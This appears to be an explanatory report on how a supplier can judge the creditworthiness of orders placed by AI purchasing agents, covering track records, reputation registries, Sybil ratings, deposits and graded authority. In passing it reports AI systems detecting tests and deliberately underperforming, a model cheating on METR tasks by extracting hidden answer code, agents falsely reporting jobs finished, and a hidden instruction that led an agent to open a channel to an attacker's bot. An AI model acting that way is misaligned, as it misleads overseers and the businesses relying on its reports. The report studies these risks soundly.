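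An agent can also have a good record because it avoids difficult tasks. Perhaps Firm B's agent orders on credit only when the month's cash is already in the bank, and passes everything else to a clerk. This is sensible, and the record remains a good guide as long as the agent keeps doing it, but becomes misleading if Firm B removes the clerk and lets the agent place every order. *READY or Not* (2026), which studies agents that hand doubtful cases to human reviewers, applies its statistical bound only to the cases the agent kept. Its rule for handing over cases is also fixed before the 375 test cases used for the bound are examined. The supplier should likewise decide which past orders are comparable before seeing how they turned out.

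### Failures that come together

Payments by one firm are not independent. Firm B may pay every invoice for two years, then become insolvent and default on all its open orders at once. Twenty-nine payments in one good year are evidence about that year, and the formula's 9.8% does not account for a bad year.

Agents' failures are also linked through software, because copies of a model share its weaknesses. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Different models can share weaknesses too. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right.

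Suppose the supplier ships on credit to ten firms whose agents each have a 1% chance of causing a default. If the failures are independent, the chance of two or more defaults is about 0.4%. If all ten agents run the same model and one malicious catalogue entry would fool them all, there could be a 1% chance of losing all ten shipments, worth 360,000 in total. The expected loss is 3,600 in both cases, so the supplier would not notice the difference from average losses.

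*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a short mathematical example of how attempts can be connected. Suppose every attempt in a series succeeds if a hidden condition is present and fails if it is absent, and the condition is present with probability *r*. Each attempt then succeeds with probability *r*, but the probability that two attempts both succeed is also *r*, rather than the *r*² it would be if the attempts were independent. Tests of single attempts would never reveal this connection.

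### Rare and severe failures

Most losses on an order are limited to its value, but an agent with access to the supplier's systems could do more damage. Suppose that one order in 1,000 leads the agent to leak the supplier's customer files, at a cost of 2 million. The expected loss would be 2,000 per order, which would wipe out the expected gain from shipping at a 0.95 chance of payment. A record of 299 orders would contain no such leak about 74% of the time. The supplier would need 2,995 orders without a leak to put the 95% limit on the leak rate below one in 1,000.

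Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average. In their customer service tests, serious violations were rare in the newest models. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of error that leads to disputed invoices.

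A record can give even less reassurance about kinds of failure nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that developers keep testing until an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure drops below a threshold they chose beforehand. Testers have to calculate the bound from the failures they observe, because without assumptions about how failures are distributed, a bound set before testing would have to be 100%, since there could always be more kinds of rare failure. The simplest form of the method also needs test cases drawn independently from a single distribution, and a supplier's orders bear little resemblance to such a sample.

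The number of future orders also matters. At a failure rate of 1%, the supplier has a 63% chance of at least one default in 100 orders. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how many later attempts a clean record can cover in tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, where a clean record means no successes. If an agent fails ten attempts at each of a task's four steps, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 later attempts, provided each failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit falls to ten attempts.

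### Why test results differ from conduct in use

An agent with few real orders may come with test results. These can cover hundreds of cases, including large orders and attempted fraud, which a short record will lack. But the supplier has to assume that the agent will behave in use as it did in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test does not check it.

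One reason a track record may fail as evidence is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which leading models detected tests, deliberately underperformed in them, or reasoned about pretending to share their trainers' aims. These controlled experiments do not show how often commercial agents behave this way.

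A small amount of evaluation awareness would be enough to spoil a test. Suppose an agent mishandles 20% of real orders but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 90% of the time. It will fail only 2% of test orders, and will pass 29 in a row more than half the time. More tests would help the supplier estimate the 2% more precisely, but not the 20%. Real orders are better evidence, as long as the agent has no sign that the supplier is using them as a trial. Evaluation awareness matters less when assessing Firm B's solvency, which doesn't depend on whether the model recognises a test.

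Test results also depend on what the tester counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to measure its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

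| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. The figures also suit different purposes. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored the rules might learn something from the highest figure, but a business that needs the work done properly should start from the lowest.

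The supplier faces the same choice. Suppose Firm B paid 26 of its 29 invoices on time and the other three ten days late. The upper limit on the failure rate is 9.8% if the supplier counts the late payments as successes, 10.9% if it leaves them out, and about 25% if it counts them as failures. The contract requires payment by day 30, so strictly the supplier should use the last figure. But a payment that is ten days late does not cost it 36,000, so it would do better to estimate lateness and default separately.

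An agent's own reports are a poor basis for counting how often it has performed. In Li and colleagues' tests, about 10% of failures on average were cases where the agent changed a record but left it wrong, sometimes while reporting that it had finished the job. A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Measured accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set.

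A cleaner test record is not always more reassuring. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. It said it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Only deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a supplier will never have, could settle the question.

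### What outsiders can see

A supplier that looks for published evidence about Firm B's agent will probably find little. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents on 30 agents up to the end of 2025 and asked the companies to correct their findings. Only four agents had a system card (a document describing a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers reported capability test results for nine.

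These figures measure what companies disclosed. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing, but the supplier can't use results it can't see. Only four of the 30 gave substantive comments when the researchers contacted them, and some may have published more since. The gaps were largest for business platforms, the kind of product Firm B would be likely to use, where 66% of the safety information was missing. The index also left out agents built for a single field, so it would not cover a specialised purchasing agent.

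Third-party tests have limits too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Even a full system card would describe the product as its developer tested it. Firm B chose the instructions, tools and spending limits, and Staufer and colleagues note that neither the platform nor the business using it can see everything the other contributed. A system card also doesn't show whether Firm B pays its invoices. For that, the supplier has Firm B's receipts, whatever other vendors will report, and its own records, which don't yet include any dealings with Firm B. It could start building those records by shipping a first order of 2,000 on credit, which would put 1,800 at risk instead of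 36,000.

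## Reputation among strangers

Before shipping anything, the supplier could ask other vendors how Firm B's agent has treated them. Their reports make up the agent's reputation. The track-record calculations assumed that every outcome was genuine, but reports may be false. A vendor that praises the agent might be a program that Firm B runs, and one that complains might be a competitor.

A good reputation is also worth money, because suppliers give credit to buyers who are known to pay but not to strangers. The agent's operator can protect its reputation by continuing to pay, or exploit it by ordering one large shipment on credit and never paying. The choice depends largely on how easily the operator could start again under another name.

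### Cheap pseudonyms

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied what happens when traders can easily replace their pseudonyms. A trader who cheats can return under a new name, so other traders cannot tell honest newcomers from returning cheats. To discourage cheating, they have to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, worse than established traders.

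Suppose 100 honest new agents and 40 returning cheats ask the supplier for credit. The honest agents will all pay and the cheats will not, so the chance of payment is 100 / 140, or about 0.71. The supplier should refuse all of them, including the 100 honest ones. If new names were expensive enough to keep away all but ten of the cheats, the chance would be 100 / 110, or about 0.91, and the supplier could ship to everyone.

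### When a good name keeps an agent honest

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds on this work with a model of an agent that chooses in every period between dealing honestly and cheating once. The agent's reputation has a level (how favourable its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). A thousand perfect ratings give the same level as ten, but greater maturity. In the model, both help attract business, and an agent lacking either attracts none.

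An honest agent earns a fee on its business each period. A cheating agent keeps part of what others entrusted to it, pays any cost of restarting, and continues from a worse position, under either a new name or a damaged old one. From the supplier's point of view, whoever controls the agent chooses between honesty and cheating.

The operator stays honest if honest dealing is worth at least as much as cheating once and starting again, after subtracting whatever else it would forfeit. Let *H* be the value of continuing honestly, *C* the gain from cheating once, *N* the value today of a new start, and *D* the other losses, such as a deposit or the cost of setting up a new identity. The condition is

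*H* ≥ *C* + *N* − *D*.

Suppose a purchasing agent earns its operator 500 a month, and the operator values each month's income at 0.95 of the month before. This 0.95 is the discount factor. If the income never changes, honest dealing is worth

500 + 0.95 × 500 + 0.95² × 500 + … = 500 / (1 − 0.95) = 10,000.

The operator would gain 40,000 by keeping the supplier's goods without paying, and a fresh start is worth another 8,000. Cheating is therefore worth 48,000, compared with 10,000 for honesty, so the operator stays honest only if cheating would also make it forfeit at least 38,000.

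By the same condition, an operator with no deposit stays honest as long as *C* is no more than *H* − *N*, the value it loses by giving up its name. Here that is 10,000 − 8,000 = 2,000, so the agent's reputation can secure an order of 2,000 but not one of 40,000.

| Value of a fresh start | Largest order that reputation alone secures | Forfeit needed for an order of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
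| 8,000 | 2,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 31,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The middle column gives the difference in value between an established agent and a new one, so it also measures the disadvantage of being new. The figures illustrate Friedman and Resnick's problem. Reputation can secure an order of 9,000 only if every honest newcomer starts out 9,000 worse off than an established agent. Even if a cheat could never return, as in the last row, the operator would need to forfeit another 30,000.

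Reputation also restrains a firm least when the firm is in trouble. If Firm B doubts that it will survive the year, it may value each month's income half as much as the previous month's. Honest dealing is then worth 500 / 0.5 = 1,000, so the firm has little reason to protect its reputation.

### When a better reputation is more tempting to spend

Gatta and colleagues show that a better reputation does not always make an agent safer. It gives the agent more to lose by increasing its future income, but it also attracts larger orders, which increase the gain from cheating.

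When reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, whether a better reputation makes cheating more tempting depends on the share of its business the agent could steal, *θ*, and the share it earns honestly in each period, *f*. With a discount factor *β*, the honest share is worth *f* / (1 − *β*) over time. If *θ* is larger than this, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation. Gatta and colleagues mostly use *θ* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.06 in their numerical examples. With these values, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting at a discount factor of 0.9, where the honest share is worth 0.6, but less tempting at 0.95, where it is worth 1.2.

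In the supplier's case, the operator earns 500 a month on 40,000 of credit, or 1.25%, and those earnings are worth 25% of the credit over time. By cheating, it could keep all of the goods, so more credit would increase the temptation. A supplier that raises an agent's credit limit after every prompt payment may eventually make cheating more profitable than paying.

Whether cheating is profitable also depends on how much of its reputation the agent keeps afterwards. In most of the numerical results, cheating was profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to start again from almost nothing than when it could keep its name and part of its record. A market that lets a cheating agent keep trading with a slightly lower score may therefore deter cheating less than one that makes it start over.

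The model is theoretical and assumes that ratings reflect how the agent behaved. Gatta and colleagues leave dishonest raters to later work, but evidence from a working registry suggests that such raters may be common.

### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents

ERC-8004, in use since January 2026, is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single organisation controls. An operator registers an agent and can link it to a file describing its services. Almost anyone can then rate the agent by submitting a number and a short tag such as "quality". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes settings like this as open environments, where no central authority governs the agents. An ordinary marketplace can expel a seller or ask for its business documents,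 but nobody has that role in an open registry.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also collected the files that these records link to, as well as transaction fees and payments. The data cover 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
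| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers with a Sybil flag | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but few of the files listed a service, and tens of thousands of agents shared one description of a trading agent. The paper's abstract says that 3% to 15% of agents had a "live" service endpoint, an address where other software can reach them. But the researchers counted any agent whose valid file listed a service as live, so the share that worked may be lower.

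Sybils are multiple identities that one party secretly controls, often to praise its own agents or attack others. After researchers removed ratings from reviewers flagged as Sybils, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no ratings left. A supplier that found a well-rated agent there would usually have no evidence from unflagged reviewers.

### What a Sybil flag means

A new blockchain account needs some of the chain's currency to pay transaction fees, so someone has to send it the first coins. Xiong and colleagues identified who first funded each reviewer and traced the money back through earlier accounts. If the money for several reviewers came from the same source, they flagged all of those reviewers. They also linked accounts across the three chains.

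Shared funding suggests common control but doesn't prove it. Two strangers could receive their first coins from the same exchange or the same employer, and an honest company might use many accounts to test whether agents respond. The method can also miss Sybils, because a careful operator could fund each account from a different source. The paper gives no error rate, and nobody has a list of the true owners to check against. In the abstract, the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but in the method section a linked group is only a "candidate coordinated campaign".

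The reviewers' behavior makes coordination more plausible in the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. Of those ratings, 73% gave the same score, 70. On Base, one operator used a contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. The flag excludes funding through contracts, so it can miss groups like this one.

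Ratings flagged as coordinated can raise or lower an agent's score. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money by trusting these scores. The figures describe three young markets in May 2026 and may have changed since.

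### What it costs to change a score

The standard provides a simple average of an agent's ratings and sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so a single extreme rating can outweigh any amount of honest feedback. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 prevents this attack but not a slower one. To raise an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ*, an attacker needs

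*n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed only one. The fee for one rating was about 0.3 cents on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum, so a score above 90 is as close to cheap talk as an AI label.

Tags don't solve the problem either, because users apply the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. Scores for the same agent on different chains also showed no significant correlation, though one would expect some agreement if they measured the agent's general quality.

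The standard does not present the simple average as a measure of trust. It warns that unfiltered ratings are open to Sybil attacks and assumes that users will choose whose ratings to count. The supplier could count only ratings from vendors it already knows, which takes little effort and excludes most fakes. But those vendors may never have dealt with Firm B, and services that would vouch for unknown reviewers have yet to develop.

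A better formula helps up to a point. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, websites and one another. Cairn starts every score at 0.5 and moves it gradually, so a single worst-possible rating lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458. By the same formula, a new agent would need 22 perfect ratings in quick succession to exceed 0.9, and these would cost about 6 cents at Base's prices.

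Simulations of Cairn show why cheap identities are so damaging. The system resisted false accusations while most raters were honest, but once false accusers approached half of the population, it wrongly condemned almost every honest agent. An attacker who can create identities for a fraction of a cent each can afford enough of them to reach that share.

The simulations also showed that agents can be too cautious. When they dealt only with partners that already had good scores, the others received no new ratings and the system almost stopped detecting liars. Its performance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed liars and false accusations, fell to 0.07, compared with 1.00 when agents chose partners at random. A market where nobody gives newcomers a small first order has the same problem, because buyers never learn which newcomers are honest.

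### Ratings tied to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with no evidence of either. The standard has an optional field for proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of the ratings with claimed proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

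Checking a rating against its payment record may not show which agent earned the money, because several agents may share a payment account and some payments go through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work is done. Of 669 ratings on Base that included a payment reference, 668 pointed to payments into the same escrow account.

An operator can also create a real payment record by sending 40,000 from one of its accounts to another, losing only the fees. A marketplace that charges a 2% commission would raise the cost of that record to 800, but honest traders would pay the commission too.

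A proof-of-payment rule has a worse flaw for sales on credit, which is that it would exclude the complaint that matters most to the next supplier. A vendor that Firm B never paid has no payment to show. The registry should also accept a signed order and a signed delivery receipt, which show that Firm B owed the money.

### Identities bound to a principal

If a registry ties each agent to a principal that cannot easily change its name, a fresh start loses most of its value. In the earlier example, reducing that value from 8,000 to zero raises the largest order that reputation can secure from 2,000 to 10,000. Knowing whom to sue may help the supplier more. If a court could make Firm B pay 30,000 on top of losing its good name, the order for 40,000 would meet the condition for honesty. This works only if Firm B still has the money and the supplier can afford to sue.

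Binding identities also makes fake ratings more expensive, because the registry can limit the influence of each principal instead of each account. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping accounts by attested identity or by shared funding. Funding is easier to check, but the registry would wrongly group some strangers together, and attackers would learn to use separate funding sources. Attested identity is harder to fake, although a determined fraudster can still set up a new company. Verifying it also costs money, reduces privacy and excludes people without the right documents.

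*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a different limit, based on who will vouch for an agent. Each participant sets the amount it trusts another with, and the system approves a payment only if enough unused trust connects the two parties. Suppose the supplier applied this idea to credit, and only two links, worth 10,000 each, connected honest traders to Firm B's network. Honest traders could then lose at most 20,000 to the network at any one time, even if Firm B created 10,000 fake identities that vouched for one another.

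This limit holds only if the links from honest participants are sound. The system needs a set of trusted participants to start from. New providers pay a fee for their first link, so newcomers again bear part of the cost. In the prototype, approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents. That is trivial for an order of 40,000 but not for many payments on Base, where the median agent with traceable income had received 70 cents in total.

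### Deposits that a cheat would forfeit

A deposit adds to what the operator would lose by cheating. The earlier example needed a deposit of 38,000, but that figure ignored the cost of locking the money away. At 1% a month, a permanent deposit of 38,000 costs the operator 380 of its monthly 500. Honest dealing is then worth 120 / 0.05 = 2,400, and cheating is again more profitable. If a fresh start is still worth 8,000, the deposit has to rise to 47,500, which leaves the operator with 25 a month.

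At that interest rate, a larger deposit still helps. Each extra 1,000 costs 10 a month, worth 200 over time, and reduces the gain from cheating by 1,000. At 5% a month, the extra cost would also be worth 1,000, so raising the deposit would achieve nothing. Gatta and colleagues find the same turning point, an interest rate of 1 − *β*. Above it, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. In their simplified case, where reputations hardly change, a larger deposit never made an honest agent cheat as long as honest dealing remained profitable.

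They also find that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into quality, because the deposit makes extra business less profitable. They therefore recommend a deposit no larger than deterrence requires. Paying interest on it would reduce the cost to honest agents.

The supplier may care more about compensation than deterrence. If it received a deposit of 36,000 after a default, that would cover its whole loss, even if Firm B had meant to pay and then became insolvent. If the registry destroyed the deposit instead, Firm B would have the same reason to pay, but the supplier would recover nothing.

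A buyer that can set aside 36,000 could almost pay in advance, which would be simpler. Leaving the money with the supplier is also a risk for Firm B, because the supplier could falsely claim that the invoice was unpaid. A neutral third party can hold the deposit and decide who gets it, but both firms then have to trust its judgement and pay its fee.

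## Deciding how far to rely on the agent

The supplier has to turn its evidence into a decision about the order for 40,000. It can combine the evidence into one probability of payment and compare that with its threshold of 0.9. It can also change the terms of the sale so that a lower probability is enough.

### Combining evidence

Suppose the order arrives with a valid signed mandate, a permission from Firm B that covers these goods, this amount and 30 days of credit. Suppose the supplier had, before seeing the mandate, put the chance of payment at 0.80, and that 90% of sound orders and 10% of bad ones carry such a mandate. Of 1,000 orders, 720 of the 800 sound ones would have a mandate, and so would 20 of the 200 bad ones. The chance of payment for an order with a mandate is therefore 720 / 740, or about 0.97, and shipping it has an expected value of about +2,920. For an order without a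 mandate, the chance is 80 / 260, or about 0.31.

The mandate has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, compared with 1.06 for the AI label, so it raises the odds of payment from 4:1 to 36:1.

Assuming that only 10% of bad orders carry a valid mandate is optimistic, because it means that nearly all of them come from impostors or from agents that exceed their authority. In the earlier example of signature and scope checks, 70 of the 200 bad orders, or 35%, passed both. If 35% of bad orders carried a valid mandate, the chance of payment would be 0.91, and at 40% it would be exactly 0.9. A supplier that loses most of its money to insolvent customers should expect at least 40% of its bad orders to carry a valid mandate.

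### Two credentials from one key

Suppose the agent also sends a signed identity token that, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 9 too. A supplier that multiplied the odds by 9 again would get 324 to 1, or a 0.997 chance of payment. This would be a mistake if Firm B signed the token and the mandate with the same private key. A bad order with a valid mandate would then come from either someone who stole the key or Firm B itself, and either could also produce the token.

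The token should be judged by how well it separates sound orders from bad ones among those that already have a mandate. If all 720 sound orders and 19 of the 20 bad ones carry the token, it raises the chance of payment only from 0.973 to 0.974. The difference between 0.974 and 0.997 would not change the decision on this order, but it could if the margin were thinner. If the goods cost 39,500, the threshold for shipping would be about 0.99, and a supplier that believed the chance of payment was 0.997 would ship at an expected loss of about 530.

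A credit report from an outside agency would help more because, unlike the mandate, it bears on whether Firm B has money. Suppose that, among orders with a mandate, 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the bad ones come from firms with a clean report. The chance of payment for an order with both a mandate and a clean report would be 648 / 654, or 0.991. The supplier should ask whether each new piece of evidence could be misleading for the same reason as the last.

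The same problem arises when a supplier asks two language models to review an order. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Suppose each of the supplier's models misses 10% of bad orders. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1% of bad orders, but if the second model misses half of what the first misses, both would miss 5%. Models also tend to move towards answers that other models have already given, so Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other models' answers from each model until it has given its own.

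### Changing the terms instead

The supplier can ask Firm B to pay part of the price as a deposit before shipment. The supplier keeps this deposit, unlike the refundable deposits discussed earlier, which deter cheating. A 60% deposit of 24,000 cuts the possible loss from 36,000 to 12,000. The gain is still 4,000, so the threshold falls to 12,000 / 16,000 = 0.75. The supplier could then ship at its starting estimate of 0.80, with no other evidence.

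| Deposit | Possible loss | Threshold | Expected value at a 0.80 chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 0.90 | −4,000 |
| 25% | 26,000 | 0.87 | −2,000 |
| 50% | 16,000 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 60% | 12,000 | 0.75 | +800 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | +3,200 |

Losing the use of 24,000 for a month costs Firm B 240 at 1% monthly interest. The supplier could take 240 off the deposit to compensate and still expect to make 560. But Firm B may have asked for credit because it does not have 24,000. And if the deposit is paid with a stolen card, it protects the supplier only until the bank takes the money back.

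If the supplier ships only a tenth of the goods, it stands to gain 400 or lose 3,600, and the threshold is still 0.9. At a 0.80 chance of payment, it would expect to lose 400 instead of 4,000, which is still a bad bet. Fixed costs make small orders worse. If each delivery costs an extra 100, the gain falls to 300, the loss rises to 3,700 and the threshold rises to 0.925.

A small order can still be worth shipping for what the supplier learns from it. Suppose that 80% of unknown buyers always pay and the rest never do. A trial order of 2,000, which gains 200 if the buyer pays and loses 1,800 otherwise, loses 200 on average. But if the buyer pays, the supplier can then ship the large order and make 4,000. Together, the two orders are worth an average of −200 + (0.80 × 4,000) = +3,000. This assumes that bad buyers don't pay for the trial order. If more than about 44% of them do pay, in order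 to get the large shipment, the chance of payment after a successful trial stays below 0.9, and the supplier should still refuse the large order.

### Graded authority

Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", under which an agent earns more freedom as others gain grounds to trust it. An agent with little trust faces mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. They treat reputation as a public history and trust as a private threshold that each party sets for each task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still not meet the threshold for a critical task.

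An agent's freedom also depends on whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent might hold a standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For a high-stakes task, it would get access only while the task lasts, sometimes after a person approves. If its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system immediately cancels its permissions and any it has passed on to other agents.

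Tomašev and colleagues mainly consider someone who hands a task to an agent, but a supplier can grade credit the same way. The table uses the earlier figures and assumes impostors send half of all bad orders.

| Evidence the supplier has checked | Chance of payment | Deposit it asks for | Threshold | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label only | 0.81 | 60% | 0.75 | +940 |
| Signature | 0.89 | 25% | 0.87 | +670 |
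| Signed mandate | 0.97 | None | 0.90 | +2,920 |

With graded terms, the supplier can accept orders it would otherwise refuse, and Firm B gets better terms by supplying better evidence. The terms should tighten if, for example, a payment is late or Firm B reports that someone hijacked its agent. The supplier also needs to cap credit to limit Firm B's temptation to default.

Tomašev and colleagues did not test their proposed framework. They warn that a system which reacts to every change may become unstable. If many suppliers cut a firm's credit on the same day because of one late payment, they could cause the insolvency they feared. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dampening changes in reputation, which would reduce this risk but delay the response to a real fraud.

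### Three governance settings

The evidence a supplier can get depends on who governs the two agents. In a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance the interacting agents share. The examples in the table apply these settings to the supplier.

| Setting | Example | What the supplier can obtain | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
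| Singular governance | The purchasing agent belongs to another division of the supplier's own company | The agent's instructions, permissions and full log, and the power to stop it | Knowing where the agent came from |
| Federated governance | Both firms have joined a marketplace with binding rules | Whatever the rules guarantee, such as verified identities, signed records, joint tests and a way to settle disputes | The marketplace or a shared agreement |
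| Open environment | The order arrives over the public internet | Only what it can verify for itself | Verification, or none |

In a marketplace, the supplier still cannot inspect Firm B's agent. Each firm keeps its own logs, and investigators can combine them only if the rules require compatible records. But the marketplace can offer protections that neither firm could create alone. It could require both agents to confirm the same terms before a sale becomes binding, then allow a waiting period in which a person can cancel.

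A firm can leave one setting for another without noticing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a service designed for human customers, some of whom start sending agents. An agent can also draw its counterparty out of a governed channel. Researchers at Zenity Labs showed that a hidden instruction could make an agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot. If Firm B's agent suggests finishing the deal by private message, the supplier should refuse, because it would lose the marketplace's records and dispute procedure.

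Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty in an open environment may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. A supplier that took this literally could not offer credit and would have to demand full payment in advance or move the deal to a governed marketplace. Reid and colleagues also recommend a written policy on whom agents may deal with, at what stakes and after what checks. Such a policy would allow limited credit to a buyer with strong evidence of trustworthiness.

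Suppliers have good reason to distrust friendly behaviour. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, language models playing the deceiver won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. A supplier should therefore not ask its own agent to judge from a chat whether Firm B's agent is honest.

Trade with AI agents on both sides was still uncommon when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are human. So for now, the person weighing the evidence is often a clerk, and the calculations above help only if she relies on the agent more when the evidence is stronger.

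### Early experiments on automation

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how people respond to the reliability of machines. Mehrotra and colleagues report that early studies of computerised decision aids found people following advice that was clearly wrong or irrelevant. They also cite Knee and Schryver, who argued that a machine's consistent performance at tasks its operator does not fully understand can encourage "blind reliance".

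In 1994, Lee and Moray studied when operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant chose automatic over manual control. The choice depended on the operators' confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the automation. A clerk who doubts her own judgement of credit risk might likewise approve an agent's order without trusting the agent much.

In a 1993 flight simulation study of complacency about automation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave some participants an automated monitor with constant reliability and others one whose reliability changed every ten minutes. When participants also had other tasks, they noticed fewer of the monitor's failures if its reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures well in both cases, so divided attention was part of the problem. A clerk who has seen 500 valid mandates and has other work to do is in a similar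 position.

People can also overreact to errors. In a 2003 series of experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues asked participants to spot a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, participants distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

These experiments used machines with one narrow function, and participants could usually see the result at once. The supplier waits a month to find out whether it was right, so it has much less chance to learn from experience.

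### How researchers measure calibration

A researcher can ask people how much they trust a system or watch whether they rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. To measure reliance, researchers often check whether people change their answer after seeing the AI's advice.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI's incorrect predictions and underreliance as rejecting its correct ones. Researchers need to report both, because a single score can hide a person's complete failure to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right. Someone who accepts them all makes the right choice 80% of the time but also accepts all 20 wrong recommendations.

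If people state probabilities, researchers can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of payment and the outcome (1 for payment, 0 for default). Lower scores are better. A supplier that gives each of the 1,000 orders above a 0.80 chance of payment scores 0.16. One that gives 0.97 to orders with a mandate and 0.31 to the rest scores about 0.07. Both suppliers are calibrated, since orders are paid as often as they predict, but the second scores lower because it has better resolution, the ability to tell sound orders from bad ones.

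The research offers limited guidance on professional credit decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks). The studies also measured reliance in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Trust in an AI agent's plans

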